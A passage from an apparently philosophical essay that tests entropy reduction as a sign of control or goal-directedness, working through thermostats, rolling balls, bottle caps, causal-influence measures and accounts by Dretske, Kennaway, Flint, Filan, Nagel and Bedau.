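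They do less well with Juarrero's other requirement, that the cause should persist. A skilled thrower who can hit any of eight bottles at will transmits 3 bits from intention to outcome, without loss or noise. Yet the intention stops influencing the stone once it leaves the hand. Measurements of intentions and hits would be the same if the thrower had steered the stone all the way, so perfect transmission does not establish continuing guidance. Testing for such guidance would require interfering with the stone in flight.

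In Juarrero's terms, the identity derived above becomes

entropy reduction = equivocation − noise

The proposal treats equivocation as a sign of control, while Juarrero holds that equivocation disqualifies behaviour as action. These claims are compatible because they concern information about different sources. Juarrero's source is the intention, whereas the proposal's is the starting state that the controller has to overcome. A good controller lets its goal affect the outcome and keeps the starting state from doing so.

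Suppose a room starts each day at one of eight equally likely temperatures below 18 degrees, and its occupant sets the thermostat to 18, 19, 20 or 21 with equal probability, regardless of the starting temperature. If the room always reaches the setting, the final temperature carries 2 bits of information about the setting and none about the starting temperature. For any one setting, the entropy reduction is 3 bits. An investigator who pooled all the days without checking the settings would find four equally likely final temperatures and a reduction of only 1 bit. The reduction is 2 bits smaller because the final temperature varies with the occupant's choice of setting.

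A deeper disagreement is over whether purposive systems lose their history. Juarrero argues that processes that run down to thermodynamic equilibrium lose the traces of their initial conditions, while organisms and other complex adaptive systems "carry their history on their backs," in the chemist Ilya Prigogine's phrase. If purposive systems are the ones shaped by their past, losing information about the past seems a strange sign of purpose.

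A woman who walks to work from her home on some days and from her sister's flat on others ends up at the same desk. Her position at nine o'clock therefore carries no information about where she set out. But she may remember roadworks on one route and avoid it the next day, so her memory can keep information that her position has lost. Entropy reduction is a plausible sign of control only in the variable that someone is trying to control. It would give a poor account of learning if applied to the learner's brain. How much information a controller must take in is a separate question.

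Juarrero also acknowledges that information theory does not explain where the set of alternatives comes from, how people settle on one of them, or how an intention has meaning. Collier asks a related question: why should the chain of information begin in the agent rather than in the agent's surroundings? The thermostat illustrates the difficulty, since all the information in its dial setting came from the occupant. Juarrero looks for an answer in the theory of self-organising systems, and counts even hurricanes and ecosystems as goal-directed because they tend to preserve their overall organisation, though Juarrero does not credit them with intentions. Readers who doubt that a hurricane has a goal will need a different test for goal-directedness.

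### Information without causation, and causation without information

The philosopher Fred Dretske set out to explain what information is without assuming a mind to interpret it. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he holds that a signal carries the information that something is so when the signal makes it certain and the receiver's prior knowledge alone does not. A probability of 0.94 is too low, so someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and has not received the information that it is.

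The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in because it would not read 72°F unless the room were at that temperature, but it carries none about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm. Likewise, two telephones that ring at the same time by coincidence carry no information about each other.

Dretske argues that this kind of information can exist between two things without a causal link between them. Suppose a broadcaster picks one of eight programmes at random, and two televisions in different houses show it. Each screen carries 3 bits of information about the other, so knowing what is on one removes all uncertainty about the other. But the broadcaster causes both pictures, and neither screen affects the other. If somebody turns one set off, the other stays on. Zero conditional entropy therefore does not establish causal determination,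 which is why the definition of determination refers to a complete starting state and the laws that govern it.

Causation can also occur without the corresponding information. Suppose three buttons, at the front, side and back doors of a house, ring the same bell, and visitors use them equally often. Someone presses the side-door button and causes the bell to ring. The sound carries the information that someone pressed a button but not which one, so about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) are missing.

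A controlled outcome is likewise caused by its starting state but carries no information about it. If a room warms from 12 degrees to 20 over an afternoon, the final temperature does not show that the room began at 12. When a deterministic process reduces entropy, the outcome has a cause but carries no information about which cause it was. The doorbell is therefore a problem for the view that such a reduction is sufficient for control. Pressing the button at any of the three doors produces the same sound, yet we would not say that the wiring is trying to produce that sound despite the visitors' choice of door.

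Dretske also complains that the quantities in communication theory are averages, whereas a particular signal carries a particular piece of information. The complaint applies to entropy reduction too. If a player moves any token on squares 1 to 4 to square 1 and leaves every other token where it is, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2. A token that finishes on square 7 must have started there, while one that finishes on square 1 could have started on any of four squares. Merging the eight squares in pairs also removes 1 bit but treats every token alike, so the entropy reduction, as an average, is the same for strong steering over half of the range as for weak steering over all of it.

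The requirement of lawful dependence matters for anyone who collects records. If an unheated room starts the day at very different temperatures over a month but always finishes at 15 degrees, the records will show a large fall in entropy. Unless something about the room or the weather causes this, the pattern is a coincidence and gives no reason to expect 15 degrees the next day. The probabilities in an ensemble have to reflect what would happen from each starting state, and records of past outcomes are only evidence of those probabilities.

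Some philosophers think Dretske's separation of information from causation goes too far. *No communication without manipulation* argues that communication requires a causal link between a source and a receiver, not just a statistical correlation. On this view, the broadcaster communicates with both televisions, but the televisions do not communicate with each other. This need not contradict the claim that one screen carries information about the other, but it suggests that the kind of information a controller can use to change something must involve causes as well as correlations.

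Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, uses a medical example to distinguish information from influence. Smoking and smoker's breath are both correlated with cancer, so each carries information about a person's risk, but giving up smoking reduces that risk and treating the breath does not. For Ismael, causal knowledge adds to correlations an account of how influence passes from one thing to another, and creatures that intervene in the world need that knowledge. This offers an answer to Pattee's doubt, because even if physicists could state the laws of nature without mentioning causes, anyone who wants to control an outcome would still have to know what to change.

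Mutual information cannot show which of two variables influences the other, because it is the same in both directions even when the influence is not. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, notes that such quantities need not reflect the causal nature of information flow, which has led researchers to propose separate measures of causal influence. For example, a wall thermometer's reading and the temperature of the room carry equal amounts of information about each other, but warming the bulb with a hand changes the reading without changing the room's temperature. Warming a thermostat's sensor also switches off the furnace, so the room begins to cool.

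## Measures of causal influence rank the same processes differently

To measure causal influence, an investigator has to change one variable and see what happens to another. Effective information quantifies the effect. The investigator sets the system to each of its possible starting states equally often, then calculates the mutual information between those states and the outcomes. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) traces the measure to Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) used it to compare the causal structure of a system at different scales.

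Setting the state by intervention removes correlations due to other causes. *A primer on causal emergence* notes that swimwear sales in June may predict air conditioner sales in July, but a shop that gave away swimwear would not sell more air conditioners. Likewise, randomly changing the channel on one of the two televisions that share a broadcaster doesn't affect the other, so the effective information between them is zero.

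### The same four rules, ranked again

The player who moved a token around eight squares already started from each square equally often. If we suppose that someone deliberately placed the token on its starting square, the effective information is H(Y) − H(Y|X).

| Rule for the move | Determinism | Degeneracy | Entropy reduction, in bits | Effective information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one square clockwise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
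| Move to square 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Roll an eight-sided die and move to the square with that number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin and move to square 1 for heads or square 2 for tails | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 0 |

Moving to square 1 has the highest entropy reduction and no effective information. Moving clockwise has the highest effective information and no entropy reduction.

The two middle columns explain the reversal. For a system with n states, determinism measures how reliably a starting state leads to one outcome, and degeneracy measures how far different starting states lead to the same outcomes:

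determinism = 1 − H(Y|X) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(Y) / log₂ n

effective information = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Every starting state is equally likely, so H(X) is log₂ n. Degeneracy multiplied by log₂ n is therefore H(X) − H(Y), which is the entropy reduction. Under the entropy proposal, this reduction is a sign of control, but we subtract it when calculating causal influence.

In fact, the 3 bits of initial uncertainty always divide into three parts:

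H(X) = entropy reduction + effective information + H(Y|X)

For the coin rule, this is 2 + 0 + 1. When a process is deterministic, the last term is zero, so each extra bit of entropy reduction lowers effective information by one bit.

This makes sense if causal influence means making a difference. Hoel (2016) observes in *When the map is better than the territory* that no state makes any difference to the future if every state leads to the same state, or if every state leads to all the others with equal probability. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) relates the two components to older ideas about causes. Determinism generalises the idea that a cause is sufficient for its effect, and degeneracy reflects how far the cause is from being necessary. Under the second rule, starting on square 5 is sufficient but not necessary for finishing on square 1. The token would have finished there anyway, which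 someone who wants it on square 1 will regard as success.

The disagreement extends beyond effective information. *Consilience in Causation* examines over a dozen measures of causation from different fields and finds that determinism and degeneracy underlie them all.

High degeneracy also doesn't mean that anything is steering. Hoel regards it as a sign of attractor dynamics, in which a system settles into a few states from many others, with or without a goal. One of Hoel's examples is a network of six AND gates, switches that each turn on only if both of their inputs were on a moment earlier. The network has 64 states, or 6 bits of initial uncertainty, and its effective information is 2.43 bits. Because it is deterministic, its entropy falls by the remaining 3.57 bits in one step, although the gates have no apparent goal.

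That fall in entropy disappears if we describe the gates more coarsely, as three pairs, and count a pair as on only when both of its gates are on. Each pair then copies the state of another, and the effective information rises to 3 bits, the maximum for three pairs. Walker (2016), in *Perspective on Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, asks how irreversible operations of this kind fit with the reversible laws of fundamental physics. Under those laws, degeneracy would be zero, because complete states never merge.

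Effective information can still help us study control if we measure the influence of both the goal and the starting state. For example, a thermostat that an occupant sets to one of four temperatures scores zero for the starting temperature but 2 bits for the setting. A room that always drifts to the temperature of the ground beneath it also scores zero for its starting temperature, but it has no setting to vary.

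### How good control hides causes

The discussion so far has covered the influence of the starting state. A controller must also handle disturbances that arrive while it is working, and here low influence can mislead anyone looking for causes.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that adjusts its output in proportion to the accumulated error. A disturbance varied randomly but smoothly for 1,000 seconds, slowly enough for the controller to keep up. The controlled variable depended directly on both the disturbance and the controller's output, but its correlation was only 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the output, both indistinguishable from zero in runs of this length. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other.

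A heat pump that can warm or cool a room shows how this happens. Let D be the number of degrees by which the weather alone would shift the room from 20 degrees, O the shift that the heat pump produces, and P the deviation that remains:

P = O + D

Every minute, the controller reads P and changes O by the opposite amount for the following minute. If a cold front lowers D from 0 to −4 degrees and stays, the room is 4 degrees too cold for one minute. The controller then raises O to 4, and the room returns to 20 degrees and stays there as long as the cold lasts.

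The output O is therefore the negative of D one minute earlier, and P is how much the weather has changed since then. Suppose that D drifts randomly with a standard deviation of 5 degrees and a correlation of 0.998 between one minute and the next. The room's temperature then has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 degrees. If the variables follow bell curves, their relationships within any one minute are as follows.

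| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.03 | Less than 0.001 |
| Heat pump and room temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.03 | Less than 0.001 |
| Weather and heat pump | No, only through the room temperature | −0.998 | About 4 |

The first correlation is so small because the room responds to changes in the outside temperature, and the temperature itself is a poor predictor of whether it is rising or falling. Kennaway proves more generally that, under mild conditions, a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change.

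The heat pump senses only the room, although the last row might suggest that it also has an outdoor sensor. It would respond in the same way to a crowd of visitors or an open oven. Kennaway points out that a controller that worked by measuring disturbances would not oppose any disturbance it didn't measure.

The data still contain some trace of the link between weather and room. Since P is the minute-by-minute change in D, adding up a long series of exact readings of P can recover how the weather has changed. But even modest gaps in measurement make this difficult. In another of Kennaway's simulations, a tenth of the disturbance's variance goes unmeasured. The controlled variable still equals the output plus the whole disturbance, but its correlation with the output plus the measured part is only 0.13.

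### The faithfulness assumption

These results matter for methods that infer causes from observational data. Such methods usually represent a causal hypothesis as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and rely on two assumptions. The causal Markov condition implies that two variables are statistically independent if neither causes the other and they share no common cause. Conversely, the faithfulness assumption holds that variables are independent only where the structure of the graph requires it, or, in Kennaway's slogan, that there is "no causation without correlation".

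The usual defence of faithfulness is that exceptions would be extraordinary coincidences. *When Dependence Disappears* discusses the well-known example of birth control pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. The two effects would cancel exactly only if their sizes matched, and on a common way of assigning probabilities to those sizes, the chance of an exact match is zero.

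That defence is much weaker for systems that regulate themselves. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that the mechanisms by which evolved systems maintain equilibrium are highly likely to violate faithfulness. The pattern of correlations in Kennaway's simulated controllers also survives small changes to their parameters. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, adds that the pills are a poor model for such cases. In a regulated system, feedback removes the short-term effect of a disturbance, so there need not be two opposing paths from cause to effect.

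Given the three correlations in the table, a method that assumes faithfulness would connect the weather to the heat pump and leave the room temperature unconnected to either. It would miss both direct links and add one that doesn't exist. An experiment can mislead in a similar way. Kennaway describes how placing a candle near a thermostat cools the rest of the room because the furnace burns less. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might think the furnace detects candles directly and look for the sensor.

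Methods of this kind can also get the direction of causation wrong. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) study systems in which a lasting change in a stimulus has only a passing effect, like the cold front above. They show that data collected after such a system has settled can lead causal discovery algorithms to draw misleading causal arrows. They suggest this may partly explain why the algorithms' results for protein signalling in cells sometimes disagree with the networks biologists accept.

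Weinberger thinks the damage is limited if investigators keep track of timescales. On this view, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat affects the room's temperature over the next few minutes but not in the longer run. A model of the settled system can therefore leave out the link without being wrong. But to use a missing correlation as evidence of control, an investigator still needs to know about the short-term link from physics, faster measurements or an experiment with the controller switched off.

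### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, tries to give information a direction by using time. It measures how much the present state of one variable, A, improves predictions of the next state of another, B, beyond what B's own present state provides:

transfer entropy from A to B = H(B next | B now) − H(B next | B now, A now)

Versions with longer histories work the same way. Unlike mutual information, the result can differ between the two directions, so people often take it to show which variable influences the other.

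Without an intervention, though, transfer entropy cannot distinguish influence from a shared source. Suppose a broadcaster shows one of eight pictures at random every second, and one of two televisions receives the signal a second late. The earlier television's picture removes all 3 bits of uncertainty about what the later one will show next, so the transfer entropy from the earlier to the later is 3 bits, even though unplugging the earlier television would not affect the later one.

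Transfer entropy can also miss real influence, for the same reason that mutual information does. In the room with the heat pump, knowing the present weather adds less than 0.001 bits of information about the temperature a minute later, once the present temperature is known. Hoel concludes that transfer entropy and some related measures either fail to measure causation accurately or are still too vague and underdeveloped.

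### Low influence where there ought to be some

A low score for influence suggests control only when the investigator knows of a mechanism that should carry the influence. The phase of the moon has no detectable influence on the temperature of a living room, but no controller is needed to explain that. Cold air coming through an open window should cool the room, so if the temperature stays at 20 degrees, something has probably counteracted the cold. Kennaway describes a procedure based on this reasoning, the Test for the Controlled Variable, which comes from William Powers's work on behaviour. The experimenter applies a disturbance that should change a variable and checks whether the variable changes far less than expected. The disturbance must be mild and slow enough for a controller to handle, or the test will miss a controller that is there.

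Evidence of this kind has two advantages over a fall in entropy between start and finish. It can detect a thermostat that keeps a room at its starting temperature through storms, which entropy reduction misses. It also excludes convergence where there was nothing to overcome. For example, the doorbell with three buttons lowers entropy, but the choice of button could never have changed the sound.

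But causes can be statistically invisible for other reasons. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that in nonlinear systems a cause may push its effect one way in some states and the opposite way in others, so its average influence is close to zero. For example, suppose a button reverses the state of a lamp. If the lamp is on half the time, knowing whether someone has just pressed the button doesn't help predict whether the lamp is now on. The button still affects the lamp, but nothing is controlling the lamp. Checking the spread of outcomes avoids mistaking this for control, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, whereas a controlled room stays close to one temperature.

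Passive stability is harder to rule out. Weinberger notes that a damped pendulum, which loses energy to friction, also returns to rest after a push, so its later position doesn't depend on the push either. Its spread of positions also narrows, so it would pass both checks.

The size of the remaining influence is an unreliable guide too. Suppose a heater responds only to the present error, strongly enough to reduce the effect of a 10-degree disturbance to 1 degree. Thick walls might do the same without any heater. In both rooms P = 0.1 × D, so the temperature is perfectly correlated with the disturbance, and any statistic calculated from those two variables would be the same for both rooms. Likewise, Weinberger (2025) shows in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that, contrary to many accounts, the centrifugal governor on James Watt's steam engines lets the engine's speed vary somewhat with its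 workload, and argues that negative feedback alone doesn't distinguish the governor from simpler stabilising processes.

Kennaway offers some ways to separate the cases. Under a steady push, a ball in a bowl settles slightly off centre, whereas a controller that accumulates its error brings the variable all the way back. A nail can also hold something still against a push, but Kennaway doesn't count it as a control system because it uses no energy source. Low influence combined with a known causal link is therefore better evidence of control than entropy reduction alone, although it mainly shows that something resists the disturbance. The evidence is stronger if the investigator also finds what is resisting, such as a furnace that burns more fuel when the window opens but no longer does so after someone disconnects its thermometer.

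## Convergence without a goal: the ball in a valley and the bottle cap

Suppose a ball starts at one of 32 equally likely places on the slope of a valley and always rolls to the bottom. The entropy of its starting place, H(X), is log₂ 32, or 5 bits, and the entropy of its final place, H(Y), is zero, so the entropy reduction is 5 bits. Now suppose a robot picks up the ball wherever it lies and carries it to the bottom. The starting places and the final place are the same, so the entropy reduction is again 5 bits. The angle of a damped pendulum and the temperature of a cooling cup of tea can also lose 5 bits of entropy, yet we don't normally think the ball, the pendulum or the tea has a goal.

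Passive convergence is the main objection to treating entropy reduction as sufficient for goal-directed control, and this objection predates information theory. *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) notes that people speak of cooling water as tending to form ice, and of two bodies as tending to a common centre of gravity. The end of such a process may interest people, but it determines the process no more than any earlier stage does, and there is no more reason to call it the purpose.

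Convergence does not even require a slope. Lee and McShea (2020) point out in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that something moving at random along a line or across a plane will eventually reach any given point, unless boundaries or repelling forces prevent it. An insect that wanders blindly until it gets stuck in a drop of glue will therefore end up there wherever it started, and its position loses as much entropy as the ball's. So Lee and McShea measure how much a greater starting distance lengthens the path, and how much more often than chance the thing moves towards the goal after a disturbance, rather than simply counting arrivals. These measures would distinguish the blind insect from a bee flying home, but a ball that rolls straight to the bottom would score well on both. Lee and McShea do not claim that any score alone can show that a system is goal-directed.

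### Accepting the ball as a weak case

One response is to accept that the ball has a goal. Samengo's argument allows this, because an observer may name any small set of outcomes as the goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, considers the more moderate view that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, but much less so than a homing missile, because it returns to the bottom only in a narrow range of circumstances.

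Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues against calling every system that converges on a final state goal-directed. Ernest Nagel had already admitted that the label would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and so distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a faulty device would count as pursuing the wrong goal instead of failing to reach its own. For instance, an air conditioner stuck at full power would have the goal of freezing the occupants. Saying that a system has a goal only when its final state interests somebody doesn't help, because undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and a marble would have one if a person cared where it came to rest.

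Flint's *The ground of optimization* also counts the ball as an optimizing system, but grades such systems in three ways. The first is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, a system can withstand and still reach its target. A program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate still gets the right answer if somebody overwrites the estimate while it is running. Builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. The ball withstands a push as it rolls, but not a barrier across the slope, and a cube put in its place would not roll at all. In the paper, adding a capable robot makes the system more robust because the robot can deal with obstacles that gravity cannot.

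Entropy reduction can register these differences if the investigator repeats the measurement after each change.

| Change to the valley | Entropy reduction without the robot, in bits | Entropy reduction with the robot, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A barrier stops balls from the upper half of the slope | 4 | 5 |
| A cube takes the place of the ball | 0 | 5 |
| A change in the robot's code makes it carry the ball to the top | Does not apply | 5 |

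Testing for robustness therefore still means measuring entropy reduction, but under several different conditions, whereas the original proposal needed only one measurement. According to a review posted below the essay, even this may be a smaller change than it seems, because the words "despite perturbations" in Flint's definition are redundant. A system will still reach its target after any disturbance that leaves it within the basin of attraction. On this reading, a robust system is just one that converges from a wider range of starting states, including some with barriers and cubes.

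However, goal-directed systems are not always more robust than passive ones. A boulder at the bottom of a deep pit will roll back after almost any push, whereas flipping a single bit in a robot's memory may disable it. The reviewer proposes that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer any world in a class without knowing in advance which one it is in. This requirement would exclude the boulder, but also an ordinary thermostat, whose response to temperature never changes.

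The second grading, duality, is how clearly we can separate the thing doing the optimising from the thing it optimises. A robot is easy to tell apart from the vase it moves. A tree cannot be divided this way, because its growth depends on the machinery of the whole plant and every cell has its own copy of the DNA. Duality is therefore a poor test for goals, and Flint does not offer it as one. It describes how a system is built, which we cannot infer from the spread of its outcomes.

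The third, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it worse at reaching one. Reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point, and the entropy reduction would still be 5 bits. When the ball rolls on its own, generally no microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. The tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

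Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like agency, and it does distinguish the thermostat, which has a dial, from the ball. But when railway wagons roll down a slope into one of two sidings, a slight movement of a lever changes where they all end up, even though the wagons are as passive as the ball. The lever makes the slope useful to someone with a goal without giving the slope a goal.

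### Filan's bottle cap and liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan raises two further cases against a different kind of definition, under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. One is a bottle cap, which would count as an optimiser because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. Filan replies that the cap is only a rigid object, designed by somebody who wanted the water to stay in the bottle.

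Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. The universe as a whole barely qualifies, even though it is moving towards equilibrium. Almost all its possible configurations are already close to equilibrium, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin.

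Measuring entropy reduction leads to the same conclusion about the cap. If a water molecule is equally likely to be in any of eight equal parts of the bottle at the start and at the end, the starting entropy H(X) and the final entropy H(Y) are both 3 bits, so entropy has not fallen.

The cap does cause trouble for one repair to the proposal. Entropy reduction fails to detect the control exerted by a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees through a storm. An investigator could detect it by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the thermostat, but the same test would count the cap as exerting control too. If the molecule could drift from an open bottle to any of 64 parts of the room, its final entropy would be 6 bits, so the cap lowers it by 3 bits. The cap does this without measuring anything, like earplugs and unlike noise-cancelling headphones.

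Yudkowsky's rule could be used to defend the comparison by saying that the cap is not an optimiser, because "rigid object" is a simpler description of it. Filan is uneasy about that answer and offers the liver, which is complicated, as a case it does not cover. Without a liver, Filan would die and earn no money, so Filan's bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were missing or behaved at random. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising the bank balance. It makes more sense to say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion.

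Flint rejects the question of which part of a system is doing the optimizing. A person who wants money can get around many obstacles, so the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, but there may be no answer to which one optimizes. Asking would be as mistaken as asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This is a sensible response about livers, but it is less helpful to an engineer who finds a room that stays at 20 degrees and needs to know whether the thermostat or the thick walls keep it there.

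Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. Filan is playing to win, but removing Filan would make a win more likely because Shin would take over. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case correctly, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

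Filan sees agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". A good definition would then refer to what happens inside the system, so that we could recognise an optimiser without running it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that did this. One reader suggests that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and connect sensing to action in a way that tends to raise some quantity. The bottle cap does not qualify because it has no sensor, and the liver does not qualify as an optimiser of bank balances because it senses only blood. The reader is less sure about bubbles rising through boiling water, which would qualify only if we say they have the option of moving another way.

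*Selection vs Control* similarly distinguishes bottle caps, which have no meaningful sensors or actuators, from thermostats, which have both. It suggests that someone could devise a measure of "control power" that gave bottle caps a very low score, but does not supply one. Tests of this kind identify a controller by its sensor, its actuator and a working connection between them, rather than by entropy reduction. The fall in entropy may still show how well the controller performs.

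### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel wanted to explain goal-directedness in terms of observable behaviour. He began with Braithwaite's plasticity, the ability to reach one goal in different ways, and persistence, the ability to adjust when something gets in the way. A marble in a bowl has both but has no goal, so Nagel also required the variables governing the system to be independent, that is, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others.

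A thermostat shows what requiring independence is meant to achieve. If somebody disconnects it from the furnace, any room temperature is compatible with any setting of the fuel valve. Only the wiring makes the valve setting depend on the temperature. Nagel's own example was a steam engine and its governor. For the ball, Tugby explains, the laws of motion fix both the displacing force and the restoring force, so the two are not independent.

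*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* describes the condition as requiring variables that no known law of nature connects in a determinate way. Whether a system counts as goal-directed may therefore change as science advances, and Nagel doubted that the distinction always has an objective basis. He pointed out that scholars before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, because they believed each was heading for its natural place.

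The larger difficulty is saying which variables must be independent. Bedau tries five versions of the condition and a sixth that instead requires a complicated causal connection. He finds a counterexample to each.

| Requirement | Counterexample | Error |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature | Includes a system with no goal |
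| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet | Includes a system with no goal |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in blood, each responding to the blood alone | Excludes a goal-directed system |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most working regulators, which have to match one to the other | Excludes goal-directed systems |
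| Those forces are independent apart from any balance that the system itself creates | A marble in a bowl, which loses the balance if somebody shatters the bowl | Includes a system with no goal |
| The connection between those forces is not simple and direct | A pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge | Includes a system with no goal |

The shattered bowl is a counterexample to the version Nagel finally adopted. Nagel required the balance between forces to come from how the system is put together, as a thermostat's does from its wiring. But the marble returns to the centre only because of the bowl's shape, which is also part of how the system is put together.

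A defender might instead look for a difference in the parts. Lee and McShea read Nagel as excluding the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another. They also mention Ernst Mayr's distinction between "teleomatic" processes, which follow only natural laws, and "teleonomic" ones, which follow an internal programme. Nagel did not think a programme was enough to make a process goal-directed. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, his counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which a programme controls but which does not persist towards any goal.

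Entropy reduction fails as the criterion for goal-directed control whichever version of the independence condition is right. If each of Bedau's pendulums starts at one of 32 equally likely angles and comes to rest at the bottom of its swing, the entropy of its angle falls by 5 bits in every case. The independence condition alone would separate the pendulums from the thermostat.

### Benefit, energy and self-maintenance

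Bedau concludes that the marble's movement has no goal because it has no value to anyone or anything. An animal's organ of balance might consist of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, or a surveyor might set a marble in a bowl to find out how steady a surface is. The marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would now contribute to a goal because the animal or the surveyor benefits. If Bedau is right, measuring the marble's positions could never be enough to show that its movement is goal-directed, since the same 5 bits can occur with or without a beneficiary.

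One might object that the organ matters because nerves and muscles respond to it, not because the animal benefits. Bedau replies that making a system part of something larger and more complicated does not give it a goal, since a solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. This shows that complexity is not enough, but leaves open whether a particular kind of connection, such as one from a sensor to a muscle, would be. Bedau also presents value only as a necessary condition, which needs a theory of which things can be better or worse off. In Bedau's view, a plant can be better or worse off, but the whirlpool in a draining bath cannot, even though it needs a constant supply of water to continue.

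Another reply is that maintaining a goal state takes work. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* grants that in both goal-directed and stable systems, different starting states lead to the same final state, with a loss of variety. But a stable system returns to equilibrium without effort, while a goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. For example, a room kept at 20 degrees in winter cools as soon as the furnace stops.

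This rule correctly excludes the ball, but it has an odd result for the robot. The ball would settle at the bottom of the valley anyway, so the robot that carries it there would not count as goal-directed, but one that held it halfway up would. Yet both robots might have the same sensors, motors and program, apart from the destination.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen likewise limits goal-directedness to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which need a continuing supply of energy. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that this excludes Lenia, a computer simulation whose "creatures" meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness but have no explicit energy variable. It suggests placing all such systems, including the ball in a bowl, on one scale by the complexity of the states they settle into and the routes they take there. This measure would again be based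 on convergence, but it would capture more than the number of bits lost.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* that being far from equilibrium is not sufficient either. They distinguish terminal processes, which run until outside conditions allow no further change, from target-directed ones, which do work to reach a state that the system's own organisation determines. Falling objects, dissolving sugar and thawing food are terminal. So are whirlpools and the regular convection cells that form in heated oil. These look organised, but they tend to use up the energy difference that drives them, and nothing within them preserves their form once that difference is gone.

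To show how a target-directed process could arise, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen, which combines two terminal processes. In the first, two catalysts speed up each other's production. Left alone, the catalysts would eventually use up their raw materials or drift apart. In the second, molecules join into a closed shell, like that of a virus, and this process would normally stop as those molecules became scarce.

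The two processes help each other if the catalysts produce shell molecules as a by-product. Shells then tend to form where the catalysts are most active. A shell that closes around the catalysts keeps them together and cuts them off from their raw materials before the materials run out. If something breaks the shell while raw materials are available, both processes start again and continue until a new shell closes. The autogen returns to a state that neither process would have reached alone and that preserves its ability to repair itself. Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that this state has value for the autogen itself, which makes their account a possible answer to Bedau's demand for a beneficiary.

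Self-maintenance can also explain how a system can fail. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that a heart ought to pump blood because it and the rest of the body depend on each other. Rocks, tables, cars and clouds do not maintain themselves in this way. Stopping therefore counts as a failure for a heart but not for a ball that catches on a tree root halfway down the valley. For behaviour to count as teleological, Barandiaran and Rama also require that the system begin an action in relation to a goal, adapt it when disturbed, and end it appropriately, by recognising success or giving up.

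These accounts require more than a test for control needs to. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but does not repair itself or benefit from the warmth. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose designer assigns its goal, with a living system, which generates its own most basic goal of remaining viable. Even self-maintenance might not satisfy everyone, because a system can return to a state that keeps it going without anticipating anything.

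Self-maintenance is therefore a better criterion for having a goal of one's own than for controlling something. It does not make entropy reduction sufficient for either one. If an autogen could suffer 32 equally likely kinds of damage and always returned to the same closed form, the entropy of its form would fall by 5 bits, just as the entropy of the ball's position does.

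## How much entropy reduction requires information about the starting state

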